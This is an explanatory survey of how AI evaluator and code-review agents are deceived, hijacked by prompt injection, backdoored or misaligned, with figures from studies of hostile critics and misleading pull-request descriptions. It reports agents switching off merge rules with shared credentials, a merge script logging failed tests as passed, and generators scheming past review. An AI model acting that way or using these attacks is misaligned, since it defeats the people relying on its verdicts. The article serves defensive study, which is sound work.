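# How a critic or evaluator agent becomes adversarial: the realistic pathways and their plausibility

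## What evaluator agents do and what it means for one to turn adversarial

An evaluator, or judge, is an AI model or agent that gives a verdict on other work, such as a score, a ranking, an approval or a refusal. The work usually comes from another AI system, called the generator. Since about 2023, developers have used large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots and coding agents, as evaluators. They now rely on the verdicts to rank models, train new ones, check code and decide whether an agent may run a command. An evaluator turns adversarial when its verdicts start to serve goals other than those of the people who rely on it. This can happen because someone fools it, takes control of it or tampers with its training, or because training gives it goals that nobody intended.

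### Why one model judges another

People remain the reference standard for judging open-ended work such as an essay or a software design, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Older automatic metrics compare an output with a reference text, which works poorly when a task has many good answers. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model partly avoids both problems. It can quickly apply a rubric (a set of criteria in ordinary language) to any number of outputs, and its verdicts agree fairly well with human ones. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) cites correlations, often between 0.8 and 0.9, between GPT-4's judgments and aggregate human preferences on chatbot benchmarks.

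Benchmark scores mostly inform people, but reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn higher scores, so an evaluator that supplies those scores directly shapes the generator. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue against using the same evaluator for training and everyday code review. OpenAI, where they work, wants its training judges to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms from them, but programmers soon start to ignore a reviewer that raises false alarms.

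Code review is probably the use that has grown fastest. Programmers propose a change to a shared codebase as a "pull request", which somebody else reviews before it joins the main code, and coding agents now produce more pull requests than people can read. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot, its AI assistant, carries out more than one in five code reviews on the platform. Often AI both writes the change and reviews it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests written by agents, of which 248,641, or 8.8%, had an AI review. The quarterly count of these AI-reviewed pull requests rose from under a hundred at the start of 2025 to roughly 80,000 by the third quarter. These counts are lower bounds, since the method finds only agents that leave a recognisable signature. Teams are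 also trying to reduce the time people spend on review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a search for the least human review time that does not raise the number of reverted changes or incidents.

Evaluators also approve or refuse agents' actions. A coding agent normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must ask permission to act outside it. Users tire of these requests, so in OpenAI's Auto-review a separate agent answers them. In an illustration from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and refuses 7.

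Some evidence supports replacing the human here with a model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automated check stopped 89%. Testers who met the command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who met it after fifty or more requests. The testers had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, the gap is wide enough to explain why companies hand such decisions to a model. Online platforms also use models for content moderation, where the verdict decides whether a post stays up.

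### The parts of a judgment

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a compact definition, which in simplified notation reads:

R = P(X, C)

X is the work being judged. It may be a single item to give an absolute score, a pair from which the evaluator picks the better one, or a longer list to rank. C is the context, which consists of the task instructions, the rubric, worked examples and any history of the interaction. R is the verdict. P is the function the model computes, which depends on its weights, the numbers set during training.

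R can include more than a score. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) separates the result of an evaluation from the explanation for it and from feedback on the work. A critic is an evaluator whose feedback another agent uses to revise its work. It can therefore do damage both by passing bad work and by persuading a generator to make good work worse.

The formula assumes that the evaluator has everything it needs at the start, which is often false. Judging a piece of code may require running it, and judging a medical claim may require a guideline that the model has never seen. You et al. describe how agentic evaluators deal with this. The evaluator keeps a state s, a running summary of what it has found. At each step t, it chooses an action aₜ, such as running a test or opening a document, and gets back an observation oₜ. It then updates its state, sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ). When it stops, it derives the verdict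 from the final state.

Letting an evaluator gather evidence as it works can help a great deal. In one comparison on coding tasks that Yu describes, an agentic judge disagreed with the majority of human evaluators 0.3% of the time, against 31% for a model that saw only the final output. You et al. compared five agentic judges on three preference benchmarks and found uneven gains. Gathering evidence also creates a security risk, because everything the evaluator observes can affect its verdict. An attacker no longer needs access to the evaluator's initial input, since controlling something it fetches later may be enough.

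### A pipeline with an AI reviewer at the gate

A software project might use two agents, one to write code and one to review it. The coding agent accepts a task, writes a change on its own branch (a separate version of the code) and opens a pull request. The reviewer loads its instructions, reads the change and its description, runs tools such as the project's tests, and leaves comments. At this stage the reviewer acts as a critic, because the coding agent revises its work in response to the comments. When the reviewer approves, a merge rule counts the approval and the change goes into the main code without a person having looked at it. The merge rule is a gate, a point in a pipeline where the evaluator's verdict decides whether something happens.

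All the pieces of this arrangement exist. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. Days later, GitHub announced that a project's administrators could let Copilot's approval count toward the number required for a merge (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and a new commit cancels the approval. Meta goes further with RADAR, which automatically merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has adopted a related open-source system for changes by its own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Companies that automate approval generally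 still have people review risky changes, so the example is at the permissive end of current practice.

The reviewer in this pipeline depends on five things, and an attacker or a fault can corrupt any of them.

| Part | What it includes in the example | Who can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| The work (X) | Changed code, code comments, new tests, the pull request's description | The coding agent, and anyone whose text or code it copied |
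| The context (C) | The operator's instructions and rubric, instruction files in the project, linked issues | The operator and maintainers, sometimes the author of the change, and on public projects anyone who can file an issue |
| Tools and memory | Test results, retrieved documents, replies from outside servers, notes from earlier reviews | Tool suppliers, authors of web pages and software packages, people involved in earlier reviews |
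| The model's weights | Everything the reviewer learned in training | The model's developer, and whoever supplied training data |
| The verdict channel | The account, credentials and scripts that carry an approval to the merge rule | Any person or agent with access to them |

The boundary between the work and the context is weaker than the formula suggests. Until July 2026, Copilot's reviewer took a project's custom instructions from the branch that a change would merge into, where maintainers had already accepted them. GitHub (2026) then switched to the branch under review so that teams could test new instructions before merging them. But this means that whoever writes the change can also write some of the instructions for judging it. The same release put the reviewer behind a firewall by default, which limits its network access except on machines that customers run themselves.

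Tools also expose the reviewer to more sources of input. According to GitHub's documentation, it can use MCP servers, programs that supply an agent with tools and data through a common protocol, and this access is on by default. Copilot can also remember what it learned in one review and use it in later ones, so false information introduced in one pull request could affect reviews of others.

The verdict channel is easy to overlook because it lies outside the model. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied it at Bashi AI, a London financial-technology startup where he is the technical lead. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main code had an approval from an account other than the author's, as the company's rule required. In 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent working through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by him, and no record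 could establish whether he or the agent had made the decision. Two days before that period began, a merge script had logged four changes as having passed their tests, although three had failed and the fourth had no test run before the merge. Agents had also used the shared credentials to switch off the merge rule around individual merges. No attacker was involved, but the study shows that a recorded approval may reveal little about the judgment behind it.

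### Deceived, hijacked, misaligned or merely wrong

Whether an evaluator is adversarial depends on the effect of its verdicts rather than its intent. A reviewer that an attacker has fooled has no hostile aim but still merges the attacker's code. Researchers also use "adversarial" for a harmless role, in which an agent is assigned to raise objections that its users want. In CourtEval, one of the systems Yu describes, a "prosecutor" agent attacks the score that a "judge" agent has given, a "defender" replies, and the judge then revises the score.

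A deceived evaluator still pursues its assigned task but reaches a wrong verdict because something misled it. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved some commands it should have stopped when people and automated tools deliberately tried to mislead it. The generator can also deceive the evaluator. In the same post, they warn that Auto-review offers no protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could submit a request that looks harmless.

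A hijacked evaluator carries out an outsider's instructions instead of its assigned task. This usually happens through prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that a model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, with no reliable barrier between the two. Injected text in a pull request might make the evaluator approve it. If the evaluator holds credentials, the text might also get it to do something unrelated to reviewing.

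An outsider can also compromise a reviewer during training by giving it a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A reviewer with a backdoor could judge thousands of changes properly, then approve a bad one because it contains the trigger. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose this, since testers do not know which trigger to include. Like a hijacked reviewer, it serves an outsider, but the fault is in its weights, so cleaning up the inputs does not remove it.

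A misaligned evaluator judges falsely because of aims it has learned, without an outsider's involvement. These aims could come from reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its training measure without doing what its designers wanted. For example, if training scored a reviewer by how much programmers liked its comments, it could learn to please them by not mentioning faults they would rather not hear about. OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator are the same underlying model with different tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to game its own checks. Their evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on agent-written pull requests, compared with 53% on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues concede that this measure is a proxy and that no clean direct measurement exists.

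Most wrong verdicts are probably ordinary errors that benefit nobody. Some result from a deliberate trade-off. OpenAI's reviewer aims to comment only where the expected benefit of a correct finding outweighs the effort of checking it and the expected harm of a false alarm, so it lets some real bugs through. Other errors come from bias. Al Masoud and colleagues point to judges that favour an answer because of its position in the list, and Yu to judges that prefer long answers or phrasing like their own. Such bias is a reliability problem, but if somebody exploits it to win a verdict, the evaluator has been deceived.

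These differences affect how to investigate a failure. If the reviewer in the example appears to have approved a change that opens a security hole, an investigator would first check that the approval came from the reviewer, since the fault may lie in the channel that carries its verdicts. The investigator would then repeat the review several times without the suspect text or tool output. If the model now consistently rejects the change, something in its input misled or redirected it, and the investigator may be able to tell which from the log of its actions. A deceived reviewer goes through its usual checks, whereas a hijacked one may skip them or use its tools for something the task didn't require. If the approvals persist on clean inputs, the investigator would suspect the model itself, but would need more than one case to identify the cause. Random mistakes should be scattered across authors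 and types of change. Errors from a backdoor or a learned aim should cluster around a trigger or favour the same party, although an innocent bias can also produce clusters.

The fixes also differ. Better evidence and tighter control over inputs help a deceived reviewer. Removing permissions also helps against hijacking, because a reviewer that obeys an outsider can then do little. None of these measures fixes a backdoor or a misaligned aim, for which the operator has to retrain or replace the model. A second reviewer is a useful check only if it does not share the fault, and in practice the agent that writes the work and the agent that reviews it are often closely related. Of the 248,641 agent-written pull requests on which Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found an AI review, 208,145 had one from the same product that wrote the code.

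## What a hostile critic does to the agents that listen to it

An evaluator that works against its users can approve bad work, reject good work, or give advice that makes good work worse.

The damage a false approval can do depends on what the approval controls. In the code-review pipeline described earlier, a single false approval can let a security hole into the main code. An outsider who can forge the critic's verdict can get the same result without tampering with the model.

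A false rejection blocks work that should have gone through. People notice it sooner than a false approval because the author of a good change has reason to complain, although an AI author may keep revising instead. Users are also tempted to stop requiring a reviewer's approval if it rejects too much.

Misleading feedback damages the work itself when a critic tells the generator that a correct answer is wrong and the generator changes it. Later checks then cover only the wrong answer. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReCrit* that final accuracy can hide this harm, because the answers that criticism corrects offset the ones it spoils. They challenged Qwen3-max, a large Alibaba model, with feedback that carried no information about the right answer. Its accuracy on biology questions fell from 51.16% to 48.84%, so the feedback spoiled slightly more answers than it corrected. Most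 experiments on hostile critics measure this kind of harm.

### How hostile feedback spoils correct answers

Ming, Ke and colleagues at Salesforce ran the most systematic of these experiments in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (2025). A generator answers a question, a judge comments, and the generator answers again. The researchers classify judges by intent and knowledge. A constructive judge tries to help, a hypercritical judge finds fault with every answer, and a malicious judge attacks only correct ones. Earlier work had covered constructive judges, so the team tested the other two. The hypercritical judge is more realistic because it doesn't need to know the right answers, and training that rewards a critic for every fault it reports could produce one by accident.

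A judge with no knowledge picks from a set of prepared discouraging remarks. A judge with internal knowledge argues from what the model learned in training and may invent studies or statistics. A web-grounded judge cites real pages. In most of the experiments, the same model played both generator and judge. The generator also had instructions to assess the feedback critically and revise only when warranted, so the results describe a generator already told to be cautious about criticism.

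One round of baseless criticism was enough to lower GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 96.5% to 76.0%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, fell only from 98% to 93%. The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after one round with judges that invented scholarly-sounding evidence.

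| Model | ARC: no feedback | ARC: hypercritical | ARC: malicious | GPQA: no feedback | GPQA: hypercritical | GPQA: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.0% | 66.7% | 63.1% | 32.6% | 30.5% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.3% | 68.0% | 66.3% | 38.3% | 29.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 54.6% | 52.6% | 44.1% | 33.9% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 97.2% | 92.9% | 92.1% | 70.0% | 64.7% | 51.2% |
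| o4-mini | 97.6% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 68.7% | 67.7% | 58.1% |

(The paper's prose gives Qwen's starting score on ARC-Challenge as 89.6%, but its tables consistently use 95.3%.)

On GPQA, the published rates imply that the hypercritical judge led GPT-4o to change about 28 correct answers to wrong ones per 100 questions, against 26 for the malicious judge. The hypercritical judge looks much milder partly because lucky corrections offset much of this loss. It also challenged GPT-4o's wrong answers, and GPT-4o corrected 31% of them. The questions have four options, so a model that swapped every wrong answer for a random alternative would correct about a third.

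Ming and colleagues built a benchmark called WAFER-QA for the web-grounded judges. A web-searching agent looked three times for evidence supporting a wrong answer to each question, and they kept the question only if every search succeeded. This left 708 "non-contextual" questions, which stand alone, and 574 "contextual" ones, which come with a passage that settles the answer. One question is which product can be made from petroleum. The right answer is plastic bottles, but the judge argues for aluminium cans, citing a genuine account of how smelters use a petroleum product to make the aluminium.

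Most models' accuracy fell by more than 50% after such a critique, with o4-mini the main exception. These figures overstate the danger for ordinary questions, because only about a third of the sampled questions passed the filter and some of the standalone ones may have a second defensible answer. The contextual questions don't have this second problem, and accuracy fell by similar amounts on them.

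Over four rounds with a hypercritical judge, GPT-4o and Qwen often switched from right to wrong answers and back, so their final answers depended partly on when the exchange stopped. o4-mini's answers were much steadier. A stronger critic also did more damage. Qwen's ARC-Challenge score fell to 57.2% with GPT-4.1 as the malicious judge, compared with 66.3% when Qwen judged itself.

Ming and colleagues instructed their judges to be hostile, so their results show the consequences of a hostile critic but not how often critics become hostile. The results also cover only question answering, with judges that had no memory of earlier exchanges.

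### Newer models resist unevenly

All of these models date from April 2025 or earlier, but several groups have since run similar tests on newer ones. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four leading models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then challenged their answers by asking whether the model was sure or telling it that it was wrong. Some models abandoned correct answers under this pressure while others strongly resisted it, and initial accuracy alone did not explain the difference. Reasoning training doesn't guarantee stability either. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Claude 4.5 changed its answers 347 times over several rounds of challenge and DeepSeek-R1 did so 260 times, compared with only 33 times for GPT-5.1.

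Some of this may be deference to a displeased user. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the social pressure by showing models a coherent argument for a wrong option without any rebuke. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3%. On average, one sentence of argument worked about as well as ten. The models ran with their reasoning modes off, which may have made them easier to sway. Flip rates rose by an average of 7.1 points when the prompt attributed the argument to the model itself, which is worrying for pipelines in which one model both writes and reviews.

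*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to current agent work. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose which of four pull requests safely fixed a vulnerability. GPT-5 advised them. The models succeeded 71.2% of the time without advice and 30.6% with malicious advice. On the pull requests, malicious advice lowered success from 66.7% to 40.8%, which meant more bad merges. Each model faced only four web tasks and ten of each other type, so the results for single models are rough.

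The models could usually recognise bad advice when asked to evaluate it. When Robinson and colleagues had them rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), malicious advice averaged −0.47 and honest advice 0.54. Much of the failure therefore seems to lie in acting on advice without checking it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports a similar result from a group discussion of news articles, in which one malicious agent among GPT-4.1 agents got misinformation into 58.9% of the final outputs. Each honest agent had only part of the evidence, but GPT-4.1 identified every false item when it had the whole article.

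### How often a critic must be hostile to be worse than none

Honest critics help, so these results are not a reason for developers to do without critics. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding an explicit self-criticism step to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, raised its score on the MATH500 benchmark from 55.6% to 58.0%. Robinson and colleagues also tested an honest advisor, which raised average success from 71.2% to 91.1%.

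Their figures allow a break-even calculation. Let b be the success rate with no critic, h the rate with an honest critic and m the rate with a hostile one. If the critic is hostile on a share p of tasks, the expected success rate is

(1 − p)h + pm

This falls below b when p exceeds

p* = (h − b) / (h − m)

For the three types of task together, p* = (91.1 − 71.2) / (91.1 − 30.6) = 19.9 / 60.5, or about 33%. An agent that follows this advisor does better than one working alone if the advisor is hostile on less than about a third of tasks.

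| Task | No advisor | Honest advisor | Hostile advisor | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a safe download | 79.2% | 83.3% | 29.2% | 8% |
| Choosing a listing | 67.8% | 91.7% | 21.7% | 34% |
| Choosing a pull request | 66.7% | 98.3% | 40.8% | 55% |
| All tasks | 71.2% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 33% |

These thresholds are probably too generous. Robinson and colleagues gave the advisor the right answer, which a real critic has to work out. If an honest critic added only 2.4 points, as self-criticism did on MATH500, and a hostile one still removed 40.6, the break-even share would be 2.4 / 43.0, or about 6%. The formula also counts all tasks equally, but an attacker can choose the ones that matter most. If each pull-request task lost because of a hostile critic matters ten times as much as each extra one solved because of an honest critic, the threshold for pull requests drops from 55%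 to about 11%.

A critic can make results worse without being hostile. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, had language models guide a search for the best machine-learning setup, using the results of earlier trials to suggest what to try next. With Llama 3.1 8B as the critic, the search did worse than random choice on 7 of 8 datasets. The largest loss was 0.245 in AUC, a measure of ranking quality on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Even ideal guidance could gain less than 0.01. Stronger models generally did less harm. The critic and the proposer were a single model call, so the harm could have come from bad criticism or from bad use of it.

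Du and colleagues also corrupted the choices in a good search deliberately. Random errors cost almost nothing, even when every choice was random, because the search keeps the best setup found so far and a bad suggestion only wastes a turn. Choices that systematically pointed the wrong way did more harm, but on most datasets the search tolerated them in 60% to 90% of rounds. In their simplified model, a critic makes a good suggestion with probability q, equivalent to the best of m random tries, and a useless hostile one with probability β. Otherwise it chooses at random. It can beat random search only if

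q(m − 1) > β

With q = 0.2 and m = 3, for example, β must be below 0.4. Meeting the condition does not guarantee a benefit.

Ming and colleagues found far less tolerance in their generator, which replaced its old answer with the new one. A pipeline could get the same protection by keeping the earlier version and accepting a revision only if it scores better on an independent test. That works for code with good tests, but many tasks have no such test.

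A critic that misleads in every round is likely to do far more harm than one that misleads once, judging by results for search tools in *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026). Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 on a question-answering measure with accurate search results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading results throughout. It scored 39.1 when accurate results could follow an early misleading one.

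### Defences that track a critic's record

If some advisors are better than others, a system can learn which to trust. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent in a team a credibility score, for example starting at 0.5. After each question, a separate judge model rates the team's answer with a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates each agent's contribution c. The score C then changes according to

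C_new = C_old × (1 + ηcr)

where η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.1, an agent responsible for half of a completely wrong answer drops from 0.5 to 0.475. Agents with higher scores have more influence over later answers.

The method can help even when most agents are hostile. In teams with three hostile agents and two honest ones, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65% to 75.5%. Llama 3.2 3B agents arranged in a chain gained 20 percentage points, reaching 43%. But simple majority voting did even better on GSM8K, partly because errors in estimating contributions sometimes gave hostile agents more weight. On a sample of 50 programming problems, the scored teams solved 12% to 16%, while a single Llama agent solved 32% before any discussion.

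Its main weakness is that it needs a reliable judge to decide which agents are reliable. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced their judge, GPT-4o mini, with Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. An attacker who controlled the judge could presumably raise the scores of hostile agents. A good record also gives little protection against a critic with a backdoor.

Robinson and colleagues use the acting model, rather than a separate judge, to evaluate the advice. In separate contexts, the model identifies the action the advisor recommends, rates that action without seeing the advisor's argument, and chooses its own action without seeing the advice. The ratings update an estimate of the advisor's usefulness. If the two actions differ, the system follows the advisor only when that estimate exceeds the model's expected success rate without advice. This raised success under malicious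 advice from 30.6% to 66.9% but lowered success under honest advice from 91.1% to 73.9%, barely above the 71.2% the models achieved alone.

By the break-even formula, the defence gives the best average result with these figures only if the advisor is hostile on about 32% to 39% of tasks. Below that range the unprotected agent does better, and above it having no advisor is best. Even this narrow range is uncertain because there were so few tasks. The defence makes more sense as a safeguard for operators who can't estimate the risk or can't tolerate the worst case. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ignored the critic after any suggestion that failed to improve the result. Across six datasets, this turned an average loss of 0.0054 AUC relative to random search into a gain of 0.0005, which is practically zero.

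Training the generator to defend correct answers may preserve more of the benefit. Xu and colleagues reward a model most for correcting a wrong answer under criticism, penalise it by the same amount for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and give it a smaller reward for keeping a right one. Average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for a small Qwen model and from 45.40% to 55.59% for a larger one. But the critics in these tests only expressed doubt, asked the model to check its answer, or agreed. A critic that invents evidence or cites real web pages would be harder to resist.

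## Verdicts changed by text in the work under review

In those experiments the critics were hostile because researchers had told them to be. An outsider can often get a wrong verdict more easily, by adding text to the work that a judge is about to read. Whoever wrote the work usually wants it to pass, and the judge has to read it closely because the fault could be anywhere. Models also lack a reliable barrier between instructions and material, which matters more in judging because the two are so alike. A rubric describes what deserves approval and an author explains why the work deserves it, so the model has little besides wording and position to tell the rubric from the author's argument.

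Text added to the work under review can give the reviewer an instruction that it follows, or deceive it with a false claim about the work. It can also make a reviewer with tools act for the attacker, or plant a false memory that affects the reviewer later. A changed verdict is harmful by itself when it decides whether the work goes ahead.

### The formal problem

Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, set out the problem for a judge that compares two answers. Let f(x, a, b) be its verdict on answers a and b to a question x. The attacker controls b and appends some text d. The attack succeeds if

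f(x, a, b) = A but f(x, a, b + d) = B

A robust judge gives the same verdict with and without the attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the verdict changes to the attacker's answer. For a reviewer that looks at one piece of work, a successful attack turns a rejection into an approval.

The definition assumes that d adds nothing to the merit of the answer, because a genuine correction ought to change the verdict. An experimenter can easily meet this condition by using irrelevant text for d, but it is harder to meet in code review, where d may be the author's description of the change. Honest authors write descriptions too, and a reviewer needs them to understand what the code is for.

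Maloyan and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B, as judges of pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. Random text flipped 1.2% of Qwen's verdicts and 1.5% of Falcon's. Plain instructions to prefer the attacker's answer flipped about 5%. Text that an automated search had tuned against the judge flipped 31.2% and 32.4%. Shuffling the tuned text cut the rate to about 3%, so neither the extra length nor the particular words explain much of the effect.

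The search needed detailed access to the judge's output probabilities, which the operator of a hosted model can withhold. Maloyan and colleagues also did not test whether swapping the order of the two answers would undo the attack, an easy check for anyone who runs such a judge.

### How often injected text succeeds

Published success rates vary widely, and much of the variation comes from what each study counts as success. The highest figure in the 2025 work on open models is 73.8%, which *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) reports for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Maloyan and Namiot counted an attack as successful if it moved the judge's score by at least two points or changed its choice between answers. The verdict itself changed less than half as often for Gemma 3 4B. The table gives both rates for their strongest attack.

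| Judge | Score moved or choice changed | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4 | 45.7% | 26.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 42.9% | 24.1% |

The column that matters depends on how the evaluator is used. A two-point shift can reorder a leaderboard or distort a training reward, but it may not change the result of a pass-or-fail gate.

These rates probably also mix two kinds of attacker. Maloyan and Namiot tested some attackers who could only submit work and others who could tamper with the judge's instructions. Averaged over models and tasks, the strongest attack succeeded 53.2% of the time for the first kind and 68.5% for the second. Only the first figure applies to an outsider whose text is under review. Success rates also differed by task, at 51.8% for code review and 68.7% for predicting which answer people would prefer.

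Even the simplest attack, a plain instruction, gave very different results in the two papers, which share two authors and appeared within about a month of each other. It moved Gemma 3 4B's score or choice 66.7% of the time and changed its verdict 29.1% of the time, but flipped only about 5% of verdicts on the two 3B models. A success rate therefore means little without the model, the task and the definition of success. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are also several generations old.

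The evidence is thin. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their review of judge security and kept 45. Some of these study judges as defences or as tools for attackers, so fewer than 45 measure attacks on the judge itself. They also found that earlier surveys of AI judges covered security only briefly, if at all. They included preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations, which probably excluded some of the newest work.

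### Persuasion in code review

A code reviewer can go wrong without obeying any instruction. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) looked for confirmation bias in language models, the tendency people have to read evidence as confirming what they already believe. They asked four models whether each of 247 files with publicly recorded vulnerabilities was vulnerable. One prompt was neutral, and another asserted that the code was free of that type of flaw.

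The share of files that the models called vulnerable fell by between 16 and 93 percentage points. But the neutral reviewers were already inaccurate. They also called 68% to 97% of the repaired files vulnerable, and when the researchers checked each detection by hand, most pointed to something other than the real flaw. The results differ when only correct detections are counted.

| Model | Called vulnerable, neutral prompt | Called vulnerable, told code was safe | Real flaw found, neutral prompt | Real flaw found, told code was safe |
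|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 19.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 32.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 36.8% |

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost most of their real detections. DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost fewer than four points, so the reassurance mainly suppressed their false alarms. All four were older or cheaper models. The false claim also came from the prompt, which someone submitting a code change does not normally control.

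A second set of tests put the misleading text in pull requests that undid old security fixes, where an attacker could put it. GitHub Copilot, using its GPT-4 option, failed to reject 12 of 34. It recommended six of those changes and gave mixed advice on the other six, so the 35% success rate usually reported counts mixed advice as a success. The 34 were also the hardest cases available, because the researchers chose vulnerabilities that all four models had missed when told the code was safe.

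Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did worse in simulations of ten real projects' review set-ups. It approved 9 of 17 such changes at the first attempt, and 16 once the attacker could revise the description up to three times in response to its reviews. When the description was removed and Claude Code was told to ignore the commit message, it approved only one of those 16, so Mitropoulos and colleagues attribute the other 15 approvals (88% of the 17 changes) to the framing. An outsider can rehearse an attack like this because open-source projects usually publish their review settings.

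Removing the author's description of a change, or telling the reviewer to ignore it, restored most of the lost detections. Copilot rejected all 12 changes when told to ignore everything except the code. Claude Code rejected the change in 11 of 16 cases when the description was removed, and in four more when it was also told to disregard the commit message. These results may slightly overstate the effect, because the researchers repeated only the reviews that had failed, and some of those might have come out differently on a second run anyway.

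In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on newer models. They also undid real security fixes, paired the changes with 15 kinds of misleading description, and gave them to eight review agents that could search the code and inspect its history. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected most of the changes, whatever the description. Weaker reviewers tended to defer to claims they could not check, and they rejected fewer than 35% of the changes paired with the most effective descriptions.

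The wording of the description often changed the verdict. GLM-5 wrongly approved some code changes under the type of description that misled it most, but it rejected more than 80% of them when the same code came with a different type. Claude Opus 4.7 went further than the other models and pointed out the apparent manipulation in about a quarter of its reviews.

This benchmark also overstates the risk from a typical pull request. Of 2,250 changes, Melo and colleagues kept the 1,062 that at least one of two cheap models had wrongly approved. Those two models are among the eight in the final results, so selecting for their mistakes lowers their scores. The review prompt didn't mention security, which makes the test realistic for a general reviewer but harsh for one whose job is to find vulnerabilities.

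### A study in which reviewers were hard to fool

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that code comments designed to stop a reviewer from reporting a vulnerability had almost no effect. He wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one vulnerability, and prepared versions that differed only in their comments. Some versions had no comments, and others had misleading ones, such as a false claim that someone had already checked the code. Eight models reviewed the programs, ranging from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to a 16-billion-parameter open model.

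| Model | Flaws found without comments | Flaws found with misleading comments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Thornton's test uses only the programs on which a model's result changed and checks whether the changes run mostly in one direction, which they did not. Across the five commercial models, there were 14 cases in which a model given misleading comments missed a flaw it had found in the bare code, and 13 in which it found a flaw it had previously missed, roughly what run-to-run variation would produce. More elaborate deceptions, tried on 30 of the programs, worked no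 better.

The weaker models missed far more flaws overall but were no easier to mislead. The flaws models kept missing were hard ones, such as race conditions, where a program goes wrong because something changes between a check and the action that relies on it.

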